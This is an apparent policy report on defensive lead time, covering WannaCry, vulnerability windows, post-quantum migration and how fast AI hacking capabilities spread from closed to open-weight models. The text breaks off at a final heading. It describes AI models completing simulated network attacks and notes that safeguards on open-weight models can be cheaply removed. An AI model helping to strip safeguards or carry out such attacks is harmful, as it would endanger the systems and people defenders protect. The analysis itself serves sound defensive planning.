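# How long defenses take to deploy after a dangerous capability appears

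## What are defensive lead time and delay?

Defensive lead time is the time from the first credible sign of a dangerous capability until a defense covers most of those exposed to it. The capability may be a way to break into a widely used computer program, a method for making a virus deadlier, or software that clones a voice. Delay is how much longer attackers take to get the capability because of restriction, secrecy or cost. Both now matter in practice for AI policy because some developers give their most capable models to selected defenders first, reasoning that defenders need a head start.

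When the WannaCry attack struck in 2017, a defense existed but most of its potential users had not adopted it. In March, Microsoft had issued a patch, a software update that repaired a vulnerability (a flaw attackers can use) in Windows. On 17 March and again on 28 April, NHS Digital, which ran national computer systems for England's health service, asked hospitals to apply the patch. On 12 May, WannaCry, a program that locks computers and demands a ransom, spread through the same flaw. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), the attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, and led to the cancellation of an estimated 19,000 appointments. Most of the infected machines ran a version of Windows for which the patch had been available since March. By the evening of 14 May, 44% of general practices had applied it.

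That 44% is the defense's coverage, the share of exposed people, machines or suppliers it protects at a given time. The adoption half-life is the time it takes for half of those still unprotected to adopt a defense. With a constant half-life of 30 days, half of the machines remain unprotected after 30 days, a quarter after 60 and an eighth after 90.

The word "most" in the definition of lead time is a convention, and a defense that covers the majority can still leave a good deal of harm. Of the 80 trusts that WannaCry disrupted, 46 did not count as infected. Some had shut down their own systems as a precaution, and others lost access to records they shared with an infected trust.

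### The five stages

Lead time has five stages: recognizing the threat, designing a defense, testing and producing it, distributing it, and persuading those exposed to adopt it. For the Windows 7 machines in English hospitals, the first four were complete by mid-March 2017, and only adoption remained. A minority of the infected machines ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer patched. Their owners had not got past the second stage and could only disconnect the machines from the network.

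In software generally, the slow part comes after a flaw is found. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, argue that frontier AI has so far sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them. Developers must check that a patch does not break the product, and the administrators who receive it must check again while keeping their own services running. They have reason to be careful, since a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world in 2024. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* goes further, treating the practice of finding, disclosing and patching in sequence, over weeks and months, as broken. If that is right, defenders would have to run some of the stages at the same time.

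In biology, the main bottleneck is producing and distributing defenses, because a vaccine can't be copied like a software patch. Defenders rely on biosurveillance, the continuous collection and analysis of samples and health data to detect outbreaks, and on medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. *Small models, big threats* (2026) argues that using AI to design and deploy a bioweapon may be much easier than using AI to produce a vaccine and get it to a population, even for public institutions with far more computing power than the attacker. This is a judgment about relative difficulty, not an estimate based on timings. Adoption can fail in biology too. Ee and Kraprayoon note that China kept Covid-19 out for about two years, but many of its vulnerable elderly people had not taken the vaccine, and its vaccines were less potent than the Western mRNA ones. When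 the restrictions ended, a wave of deaths followed.

Some defenses don't require the people at risk to adopt anything. In synthesis screening, for example, DNA suppliers check what a customer orders and who the customer is. Screening protects the public only through these suppliers, so any measure of coverage has to count suppliers.

Recognizing a harm and deciding politically to act on it can also take up most of the delay. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out that society took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood. They expect AI to be harder in one respect, because it often causes harm less directly than cigarettes do. For example, few voters can tell which of their false beliefs came from a synthetic video, so the harm may never be fully recognized.

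Anyone measuring preparedness therefore has to say which stage they are measuring. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes patch adoption rates as an indicator for cyberattacks and the size of countermeasure stockpiles as one for chemical and biological attacks. Patch adoption rates measure the end of the process, while stockpile size only measures progress through production. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists synthesis screening, incident response protocols and media literacy programs among the available defenses, and describes current efforts of this kind as uneven and largely untested.

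### When does the clock start?

Lead time runs from "the first credible sign", and at least four events can serve as that sign.

The earliest point from which to measure the delay is a forecast of the capability. DARPA and ARPA-H, two American research agencies, acted on such a forecast when they funded work to harden infrastructure before AI tools for finding vulnerabilities had spread. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* argues that the cyber capabilities of the newest models continued a visible trend and should not have surprised anyone. On that view, the delay began some time before policymakers noticed those capabilities.

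A private demonstration comes next, when only the developer and perhaps a few others know the capability exists. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model from the public. It gave access only to selected technology companies, an arrangement called a restricted release, so that they could strengthen their defenses first. Anthropic decided to withhold the model because of tests done before 7 April, so the defenders' period is longer when counted from the private demonstration than from the announcement. The same interval has existed for longer in software, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker and the two agree on an embargo, keeping the flaw secret while the maker prepares a fix.

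Public disclosure reveals the flaw to attackers as well as defenders. A flaw that has been disclosed but is still unpatched on some machines, such as the one WannaCry exploited, is called an n-day.

Delay can also be measured from the first attack, which may come before the other possible starting points. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before anyone has disclosed it, so the maker has no days to prepare. Google's researchers tracked 90 of them in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026).

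The measured time depends heavily on which of the four starting points is used. In July 2016, two official reviews warned England's Department of Health that cyberattacks could cut off access to patient records. General practices reached 44% coverage about ten months after that forecast, 58 days after NHS Digital's first alert, and two days after the attack.

Published figures with different starting points are harder to reconcile, because they usually differ in other ways too. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, estimates the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at minus seven days, meaning that exploitation begins on average seven days before the patch is released. Verizon's 2026 study of more than 13,000 organizations found a median of 43 days between detecting a vulnerability and fully patching it, according to CyberScoop. Adding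 the two to get 50 days of exposure would be misleading, because one is a mean and the other a median, one describes the earliest attackers and the other ordinary defenders, and they do not cover the same set of flaws. A mean can also fall below zero because attackers used a few flaws for months unnoticed, even if most exploitation follows the patch.

The right starting point depends on what the measurement is for. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends basing security policy on demonstrations of capability, before deployment, while labor policy can wait for measurable changes in jobs and wages. Waiting assumes that disruption takes years and leaves time to react, which a government planning for a cyberattack or an epidemic cannot count on.

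### Delay and the adaptation buffer

Delay means that attackers get a capability later than they otherwise would. An embargo delays them by keeping information secret, and a restricted release does so by limiting who has access. High training costs can also delay attackers unintentionally, as long as only a few companies can afford to train a given model, but the cost of matching a given level of performance falls quickly. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) lists controlling access to leading models and limiting exports of critical hardware as possible ways to give defenders more time.

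Restricting access works only while the developer controls the model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and once people have downloaded them, nobody can withdraw access. Anyone who has the parameters can often remove the built-in safeguards cheaply. Theft and leaks have the same effect as publication. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta offered its Llama model to researchers on request and that somebody put it online a week later.

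The best-known name for the time available to defenders is the "adaptation buffer", from Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The buffer is the gap between frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence at a given time, and widely available ones. During this gap, defenders can see what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare for it. The delay for a particular attacker can differ from the buffer, since a government that steals a model has it long before the public does.

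Toner's argument rests on a distinction between two targets for policy. One is the frontier, meaning whatever the largest and most expensive systems can do at a given time, which a regulator can follow by watching the few companies able to build them. The other is a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the American power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. The first model to reach such a level may cost a fortune, but each later one costs less, until a model with that capability can run on a home computer. Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by monitoring enrichment plants and end up monitoring anyone who owned enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Misuse is a problem of fixed capabilities, so she prefers a limited delay, used well, to trying to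 prevent their spread forever.

Defenses also have to meet a fixed level of capability. Before a given capability becomes cheap, a water utility needs protection against the attacks that capability makes possible. Each time the frontier reaches a new level, another buffer opens, perhaps before defenders have made use of the last one. Toner herself thinks defenders' odds are poor if several new threats arrive within a few years.

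Toner would not rely on defenders using a newer model than attackers have, though she grants that this will help in some cases. In *Helen Toner*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, she explained that the people who run water plants and power grids need finished tools they can install, and that thousands of such operators will take longer to work through their old code than a teenager will take to try out a new model. A better model does little to speed up the distribution and adoption of defenses.

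Toner doesn't define precisely when her buffer begins. She describes it as the gap between frontier and widely available models, which suggests that it begins when a frontier model first has the capability. But she also lets it begin at a "clear forecast of capability", and in 2025 she thought that point had already come for models able to help novices make known pathogens. Ee and Kraprayoon start it at the first demonstration. The difference matters because Toner suggests lengthening the buffer both by pushing back wide availability and by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Earlier forecasting lengthens the buffer by letting defenders start sooner, but unlike pushing back wide availability, it doesn't delay attackers.

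The danger of a capability becoming widely available depends on how far defenses have progressed by then. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) includes this in its definition of a risk threshold, so the same open-weight model can be above or below the threshold depending on how resilient the receiving society is at the time of release.

### Avoidance, defense and remedy

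Bernardi and colleagues sort defenders' options by where they act in a chain of five links: developers create a capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it harmfully, an initial harm follows, and the harm has a wider impact. Measures aimed at the first two links, including delay, change the capability or who can get it. Adaptation acts on the other three links without changing the capability or its spread, and lead time is how long adaptation takes.

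The paper's running example is a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, which are tailored to trick a particular employee into giving away access to a company's files.

- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The company can make its employees' names and contact details difficult to find.
- Defense accepts that the emails will arrive and tries to stop them from working, for example by training employees to spot them.
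- Remedy accepts that the criminal has got in and limits the damage. The company can plant false documents among the real ones, so that a foreign government that buys the stolen files cannot trust them.

"Defense" in this scheme is narrower than in "defensive lead time", which takes in all three.

The authors add that a society has to repeatedly assess the risks, choose among possible responses, then carry them out and measure whether they work. They call the capacity to do this resilience. In 2017 the English health service was weak at the last step. The National Audit Office found that the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether hospitals had followed the instruction to patch, and that NHS Digital could not compel them to do so.

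Unlike the other two kinds, remedies can work against an attack nobody foresaw. A hospital that can run on paper for a weekend does not need to know which flaw the attacker will use. Of the 25 acute hospital trusts that WannaCry infected, 20 kept treating urgent and emergency patients throughout. But remedies need testing as much as patches do. The Department had written a plan for responding to a cyberattack but had never rehearsed it with local hospitals, and when WannaCry hit, nobody was sure at first who should lead.

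## When does a delay reduce harm, and by how much?

A delay reduces harm only if people become better protected while it lasts. How much it helps depends on how long the defense takes to prepare, how quickly those exposed adopt it, and how long attackers have to wait. The simple model below, made for this report with invented numbers, combines these three factors.

### A model of exposure

Suppose a new attack method appears on day 0 and defenders start work at once. They need L days to design, test and distribute a defense, and until then everyone is unprotected. Adoption then begins, and the unprotected share halves every τ days (the adoption half-life). Attackers get the method after a delay of d days, and the harm they then do each day is proportional to the share still unprotected.

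Exposure is the sum of the daily shares of people who are unprotected, measured in days of full exposure. A day on which everyone is unprotected counts as 1, and a day on which a quarter are unprotected counts as 0.25.

Without any delay, the preparation period contributes L days. The adoption period contributes τ/ln 2, or about 1.44τ, which is the area under a curve that starts at 1 and halves every τ days. A delay cuts off the beginning of this exposure:

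- If attackers get the method before adoption starts (d ≤ L), the remaining exposure is (L − d) + τ/ln 2.
- If they get it later (d > L), the remaining exposure is (τ/ln 2) · 2^(−(d − L)/τ).

If a defense needs 100 days of preparation and then has an adoption half-life of 30 days, the total is equivalent to about 143 days of full exposure, 100 from preparation and about 43 from adoption. A 90-day delay removes 90 of those days, or 63%. A 130-day delay covers the preparation and one half-life of adoption, so only half of the 43 days remain and the total falls by 85%.

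A slower defense might need 300 days of preparation and have a half-life of 365 days, for example if people have to be vaccinated or equipment has to be replaced. Without a delay, exposure is about 827 days. A 120-day delay removes 15% of that, and removing half would take a delay of about 428 days.

The percentages can mislead, because the 120-day delay removes more days of full exposure than the 90-day delay. It looks weak only because so much exposure remains afterwards. Each day of delay removes a full day of exposure only while the defense is still being prepared. In the first example, an extra day removes half a day of exposure by day 130 and a quarter of a day by day 160, because fewer people are left to protect.

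### When a delay is worth little or nothing

These results assume that defenders start on day 0. If the threat becomes public only when attackers get the method on day d, and defenders start then, everyone is unprotected for the next L days. Exposure is then L + τ/ln 2 however long the delay was, so the harm comes later but is just as large. If defenders in the first example start on day 60 of a 90-day delay, they use only 30 days of it, and the delay removes 21% of exposure instead of 63%. Secrecy makes a late start more likely, since defenders have no reason to prepare for a threat they have not heard of.

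Coverage may also never reach 100%. If a tenth of the machines in the first example never get the defense, they add 0.1 days of exposure every day they stay in use. Exposure over the ten years after the first sign is then about 494 days, and a 90-day delay removes only 18% of it. The Windows XP computers in English hospitals in 2017 were machines of this kind. A longer delay would have helped only if the hospitals had used it to replace or disconnect them.

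A secret can also get out early. If a planned 90-day delay has a 1% chance of ending each day, it lasts about 59 days on average and removes about 41% of exposure. This can happen without theft, because other people can make the same discovery. In March 2026, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) estimated how large a quantum computer would have to be to break a common type of encryption, but withheld the circuits for the attack. By June, about three months later, an independent group had openly published a construction that needed comparable computing resources for the central step, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026).

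Some defenders cannot prepare without the restricted capability. For example, a programmer may need the same AI model as the attackers to find the same flaws. Defenders without access cannot start preparing until the restriction ends, so the delay does not help them. If the defenders who do have access protect 40% of the exposed machines, the 90-day delay reduces total exposure by about 25%.

Defenders sometimes need only a warning, not the capability itself. The researchers who withheld their circuits published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check that the circuits have the claimed properties without seeing them. Defenders could learn how serious the threat was without attackers getting a design to copy. In another case, defenders needed the capability. ACS's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* reports that Claude Mythos found a way to compromise HAWK, an algorithm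 under consideration as an encryption standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then dropped it. Dealing with the weakness at that stage took much less work than it would have after organizations had built HAWK into their products.

The model adds up harm day by day, which suits attacks that criminals can repeat. If attackers strike only once, on the day they get the method, the harm depends only on the share unprotected that day, so a delay helps only if it outlasts the preparation that comes before adoption. In the first example, a 90-day delay removes none of the harm because adoption has not started, while a 130-day delay removes half and a 160-day delay removes three quarters. WannaCry, which hit English hospitals on a single day, was closer to the single-attack case.

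### Windows of vulnerability

The idea of measuring exposure over time is older than the debate about AI. In an essay excerpted in Linux Today's *Closing the Window of Exposure*, the security writer Bruce Schneier described a "window of exposure" that stays open until the software's maker has patched a flaw and users have installed the patch. In *Windows of Vulnerability*, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000) tested the idea on reports of break-ins from 1996 to 1999, which the CERT Coordination Center had collected from affected sites.

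They divided the life of a vulnerability into seven states:

- Birth: a developer creates the flaw, usually by accident, and the product goes into use.
- Discovery: somebody notices that the flaw affects security.
- Disclosure: the discoverer reveals it to a wider group.
- Correction: the maker releases a fix.
- Publicity: the flaw becomes known on a large scale.
- Scripting: somebody automates the attack, so that people with little skill can carry it out.
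- Death: the number of systems open to the attack becomes insignificant.

The first three stages always come in that order, but correction, publicity and scripting can follow in any order. In the exposure model, L ends at correction. The value of d depends on the attacker, because skilled attackers can use a flaw soon after disclosure while unskilled ones have to wait for a script. Scripting covers anything that simplifies an attack, including written instructions, so an AI model that guides a novice through a break-in would count.

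The clearest of the three case studies concerns phf, a directory program that came with popular web server software. Jennifer Myers disclosed the flaw on 5 February 1996, and several organizations explained how to fix it within weeks. The first known script for exploiting it appeared in June. Reported intrusions rose sharply in August and continued until November 1998.

Administrators therefore had about four months between disclosure and the first script, and a fix was available for most of that time. With three weeks of preparation and an adoption half-life of 30 days, the exposure model predicts that a four-month delay would remove more than 90% of exposure. But intrusions continued for more than two years, which suggests that many administrators took far longer or never applied the fix.

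The other two cases followed a similar course. A flaw in BIND, software that translates internet names into numerical addresses, led to intrusions for about six months. Administrators probably looked after BIND more carefully because the internet depends on it. The third case combined two flaws in an email server from the University of Washington. When the university announced the second flaw in July 1998, it linked to a fix but withheld the details. Six days later, an anonymous message revealed them, and its author released a script the same day.

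Arbaugh and colleagues found that in each case they studied, patches had been available for at least a month before sites reported intrusions. They concluded that automation, more than disclosure, triggered the widespread attacks, and that timely patching would have prevented almost all the reported intrusions. This supports delaying tools that make attacks easy, even when skilled attackers already know the method. It also shows that a delay achieves little if administrators don't install the fix.

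The cases studied may be worse than average, because sites chose whether to report and the researchers picked the three flaws with the most incidents. Reports may also have fallen because attackers lost interest, even though the machines remained open to attack.

*A Trend Analysis of Exploitations* (Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues, 2000) fitted the formula C = I + S√M to all three cases. C is the cumulative number of reported incidents, M is the time since exploitation began, and I and S are constants estimated from the data. Because of the square root, new incidents become less frequent over time, but their total never levels off. The exposure model assumes a constant half-life, which makes the total approach a ceiling, so it may understate how long harm continues.

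### Mosca's inequality

Defenders began preparing for attacks on encryption long before those attacks were possible. Much of the internet relies on two families of methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, to agree on secret keys and to sign messages and software. Quantum computers use quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary computers, and a large enough one would break both. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organizations must replace these methods before such a machine exists, and even earlier for data that must stay secret for a long time.

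Long-lived secrets are more urgent because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once a code-breaking quantum computer exists, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Michele Mosca's rule for deciding when to act compares three periods, as Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?* explains. X is the time data must stay secret, Y is the time needed to migrate to new encryption, and Z is the time until such a computer exists. If X + Y > Z, an attacker could read some of an organization's data while it still needs to be secret.

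If an organization takes Y years to replace its encryption and its messages must stay secret for X years, the last message sent under the old encryption must stay secret until year X + Y. If a machine that can break the old encryption arrives before then, anyone who recorded the message can read it while it is still sensitive. Suppose medical records must stay secret for 10 years, migration takes 10 years and the machine arrives in year 15. Records sent in the last five years of the migration would still be sensitive when the machine arrived. To avoid this, the organization would have to migrate within five years.

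In the exposure model, Z is the delay d, imposed here by the difficulty of building the machine. An attacker can record an encrypted message now and decrypt it later, so migration must finish X years before the machine arrives to protect messages that stay sensitive for X years. Digital signatures cannot be forged until the machine exists, so for them X is zero and migration only has to finish before Z. Google's security engineers make the same distinction, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Quantum Computing Threat to Encryption Is Closer Than Expected, Warns Google*.

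Z is the hardest of the three to estimate. In April 2015, Mosca estimated a one-in-seven chance that a quantum computer would break some fundamental public-key encryption by 2026, and a one-in-two chance by 2031. GAO's *Future of Cybersecurity* (2024) cited experts who thought a code-breaking quantum computer might arrive within 10 to 20 years. Although an organization cannot resolve this uncertainty, it can shorten Y.

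### The migration to post-quantum encryption

The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and is meant to resist attacks by quantum ones. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects America's classified networks, published guidance in 2015 on the need to prepare, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *Time to Prepare US National Security Systems (NSS) for Quantum Computing Risks*. NIST began looking for new standards in 2016. It selected four algorithms in July 2022, according to Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022).

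In September 2022, the NSA announced CNSA 2.0, which set out the algorithms that national security systems would have to use (NSA, 2022). In August 2023, the American cybersecurity agency CISA joined the NSA and NIST in urging organizations to plan their migration before the standards were final (CISA, 2023). NIST issued the first three standards in August 2024: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures.

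Preparing a standard defense took about eight years, starting in 2016. If governments had waited to start until someone demonstrated a code-breaking machine, attackers would have had about eight years to use it before a standard defense was ready.

Adoption may take longer than preparation did. Organizations must find where they use the old methods, and many must wait for suppliers to update software, security hardware and digital certificates. NIST notes that earlier changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026). A change of that length starting in August 2024 would end between 2034 and 2044.

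Most official deadlines are earlier. The US federal dates below come from Help Net Security, the British and Google dates from Infosecurity Magazine, and the 2027 date from Otto (2026), *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

| Deadline | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | A CNSA 2.0 deadline for US national security systems |
| 2029 | Google's date for completing the migration |
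| 31 December 2030 | Key agreement in sensitive US federal systems |
| 31 December 2031 | Digital signatures in the same federal systems |
| After 2030 | NIST discourages the old public-key methods and requires data owners to assess the risk of using them |
| 2035 | Target for the whole US federal migration and for British organizations |
| After 2035 | NIST's standards prohibit the old public-key methods |

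Accounts differ on whether the NSA's target for completing the move to post-quantum cryptography in national security systems is 2033 or 2035. *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones* (Ivezic, 2026) counts 162 migration dates in 24 jurisdictions and finds that regulators keep choosing earlier dates.

Some parts of the migration have gone faster than the historical range suggests. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, reported that post-quantum encryption already protected 73% of the human traffic reaching its network, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. That figure covers only connections to one company's network, not signatures or the encryption inside factory equipment, where change is likely to be slower.

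Meanwhile, estimates of how large a quantum computer is needed have fallen. Size is usually measured in physical qubits, the basic hardware units. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so designers combine many of them into each reliable "logical" qubit.

An analysis first posted in 2019 estimated that breaking RSA-2048, a common form of RSA, would take about 20 million physical qubits. In May 2025 the same Google researcher cut that estimate twentyfold, according to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026). *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), from October, is among the newest results and relies on a type of qubit designed to suppress one kind of error. The table compares its result with earlier estimates that the paper cites and with those in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*.

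| Estimate | Encryption broken | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA-2048 | About 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2021, with a special quantum memory | RSA-2048 | 13,436 | 177 days |
| March 2026, superconducting qubits | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| 2026, "Pinnacle" design | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |
| 2026, trapped ions | 256-bit elliptic curve | 20,000 | 26 days |
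| October 2026, cat qubits | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

Another 2026 design, based on atoms that the machine can rearrange, needs as few as 10,000 qubits. But the counts are not directly comparable, because designs with fewer qubits usually run longer or assume hardware that is harder to build. Low counts are also not new, as the 2021 row shows. The March 2026 paper describes its own half-million-qubit machine as better understood and probably more feasible than Pinnacle, which needs far more connections between qubits. The fall from 20 million qubits to under a million is stronger evidence that Z has shortened, because it came from better methods on broadly similar hardware.

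The exposure model gives a rough estimate of how much the early start reduces exposure. Suppose we count from 2016, adoption begins in 2024, and the machine arrives in 2029, the year of Google's deadline. Suppose also that 90% of systems migrate within ten years, the fast end of NIST's range. The model then gives 1.4 years of full exposure, compared with 12.3 years if the machine had existed from the start, a reduction of 89%. If migration takes twenty years, the reduction is 71%.

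Those figures apply to signatures, most of which defenders began early enough to protect. They began too late for many messages that must stay secret for ten years, because anyone who recorded one after 2019 could read it in 2029 while it was still sensitive. With the faster migration, about three quarters of the unprotected traffic sent since 2016 would be exposed in this way if attackers had recorded it all.

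On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers based on work by an unreleased version of Claude. One described new ways for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, while the other three supported the security of this kind of encryption (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). The attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. A group of cryptographers who reviewed it warned against postponing the migration to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far fewer resources.

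Two days later, the NSA called for an immediate acceleration. It said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that put existing systems at risk. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) notes that the agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms. *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* (CBS News) reports that the NSA and two other agencies also said in a joint statement that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". On 3 December, NIST (2026) expressed confidence in its new standards but told organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans.

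If AI found a practical weakness in the new standards, defenders would have to prepare another replacement, and L would start again. The NSA therefore wants "cryptographic agility", the ability to exchange one algorithm for another quickly. Agility can shorten the adoption of a new algorithm, but not the years cryptographers need to find and test it. Agility is hardest to achieve in equipment with encryption built into the hardware, because owners may have to replace the whole device.

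## How soon do dangerous AI capabilities spread?

Nobody can directly observe when attackers get an AI capability, so researchers usually measure a proxy, the open-weight lag. This is the time between the release of a closed model, which users can reach only through its developer, and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. Estimates from 2026 range from about 4 to 14 months, and most concern cyberattacks.

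### Why access spreads

Training a model turns money into computing operations, and operations into performance. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write this as p = f_a(f_h(i)). Here i is the money invested, f_h converts dollars into operations and depends on the price of chips, f_a converts operations into performance and depends on the algorithms, and p is the resulting performance. Both conversions improve over time, which has two effects:

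- The access effect: a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it.
- The performance effect: a given budget buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders stay ahead and tend to discover new capabilities first.

Dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first at a few rich companies and reach others later. Pilz and colleagues argued that protective measures depend on the time in between, which Toner named the adaptation buffer two years later.

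By their figures, the number of operations needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Together, these trends halved the cost of a fixed capability about every six and a half months. The price of training one kind of image classifier fell at about that rate, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

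At that pace, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $65 million in four months and $1 million in about three and a half years. The rates for language models may differ, but cheaper training alone is unlikely to explain why some developers are only a few months behind the leaders. Those developers probably already spend on a similar scale, or save money by learning from the leaders.

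The capability spreads to everyone else when one of these developers publishes its model's parameters. People who could never have trained the model can then run it.

Methods spread too. Much of what an AI system can do depends on its harness, the program that gives the model tools and divides up its work, and anyone can combine a published harness with an open-weight model. Developers can also train a model on a rival model's answers or reach the same capability independently. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 30 April 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced about three weeks before the report, had completed it in 3 of 10, and no earlier model had completed it.

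GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so OpenAI can still monitor its users and ban them. It loses that control if the model is stolen. The open-weight lag doesn't capture theft, because a thief has no reason to publish the model.

### Estimates of the open-weight lag

In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated the lag at about four months for AI capabilities overall. A model can match another on average and still be worse at hacking, so defenders of computer systems need a separate estimate for hacking.

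AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares the cyber capabilities of open-weight and closed models. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that call for more than ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested whether models could carry out whole attacks on simulated networks. On the 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months before it.

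From these two results, AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such networks and they have no active defenders. The true lag may be slightly shorter, since AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models.

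Those models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far in the 32-step attack, but an attacker can afford many more attempts with it.

Tests with prepared targets may not reflect what happens with real software. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a preprint from November that has not yet gone through peer review, tried to date when AI systems first did this work on real programs. They collected more than 53,000 sources, including papers, company reports and accounts from the people who maintain software. AI agents then scored the most relevant results on five points:

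- the task: finding a flaw, confirming it, fixing it or checking the fix;
- autonomy, on a scale from A0 (no contribution) to A5 (choosing targets and working on them over long periods);
- correctness, the share of results that held up;
- access: the developer only, selected partners, anyone who signs up, or anyone who downloads the model;
- the strength of the evidence, from a developer's own claim to independent confirmation.

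The important level is A4, at which a system completes a task on a given target without human help and most of its results are correct. Two of the authors reviewed every step in the resulting timeline, and they based their conclusions on the 85 steps with direct evidence from real software. In a first check, they had agreed with the agents on only 10 of 16 autonomy levels. Agreement rose to 15 of 16 after the agents rescored everything under rules the authors had spelled out, so the second figure partly measures how well the agents followed instructions. The preprint also compares these capabilities with a decade of public records on how fast developers fix flaws and attackers exploit them.

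XBOW, a commercial agent, was the first system to reach A4 in finding and confirming flaws, around June 2025. Organizations that pay for reports of flaws judged 72% of its reports genuine. An agent running on an open-weight model reached the same level about 10 months later, in April 2026. The gap was about 14 months at expert correctness, where roughly nine in ten results hold up, from August 2025 to October 2026.

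Lbath and colleagues call these intervals upper bounds, because somebody may use an open-weight model successfully long before anyone documents it. However, if a company had the capability privately before its first public report, the real interval was longer. The estimates also depend on a few early reports. Without the earliest source at either end, the 10-month estimate for finding flaws could be anywhere from 8 to 16 months, and the 14-month estimate could fall to 5.

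The same preprint estimates the lag from scores on twelve security benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. For each benchmark, the researchers compared the closed and open-weight models that had set a new record for their type since 2024. The open-weight scores trailed the closed ones by about 8 months, with a range of 5.4 to 10.0 months.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
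|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Capabilities overall | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two recent open-weight models on cyber tasks | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 |
| Lbath and colleagues, November 2026 | Record scores on twelve security benchmarks since 2024 | About 8 |
| Lbath and colleagues, November 2026 | First documented use on real software without human help | About 10–14 |

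The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. AISI tested two recent models, while the 8-month figure is an average over almost three years, including the time when AISI was measuring longer lags. If the lag is shrinking, that average will be too high for the newest models. The last row measures something different, because a capability appears in the record only after someone has built a harness around a model, used it on real software and published the outcome.

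All of these methods are biased toward short lags, because researchers can only measure a lag once an open-weight model has matched the capability. In May 2026, Mythos Preview reached expert correctness on code that specialists and automated tools had examined for years. By 7 November, Lbath and colleagues had found no public or open-weight system that had done the same, so the lag was already about six months and had not ended.

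### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

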